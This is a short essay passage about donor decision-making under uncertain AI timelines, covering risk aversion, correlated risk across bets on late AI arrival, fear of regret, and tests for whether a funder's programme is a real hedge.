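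Risk aversion is a different motive. A donor may prefer a certain one unit of good to a 5% chance of 30 units, although the gamble is worth 1.5 on average, because they dislike the thought of having made no difference. If a hundred donors each took an independent gamble like this, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. But if every gamble depends on AI arriving late, they all fail if it arrives early, and adding more donors doesn't spread the risk. This shared risk is a good reason for the field as a whole to mix early and late projects, but not for each donor to avoid the gamble.

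People can also mistake fear of regret for caution. Ord notes that people dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but feeling foolish afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

Reluctance to change course is harder to spot, because a funder can always call an old programme a hedge against late arrival. A fair test is whether the funder would start the programme today with new money. Another is what forecast would make them stop, since a funder who would make the same grants whether the chance of early arrival was 10% or 90% is not hedging.
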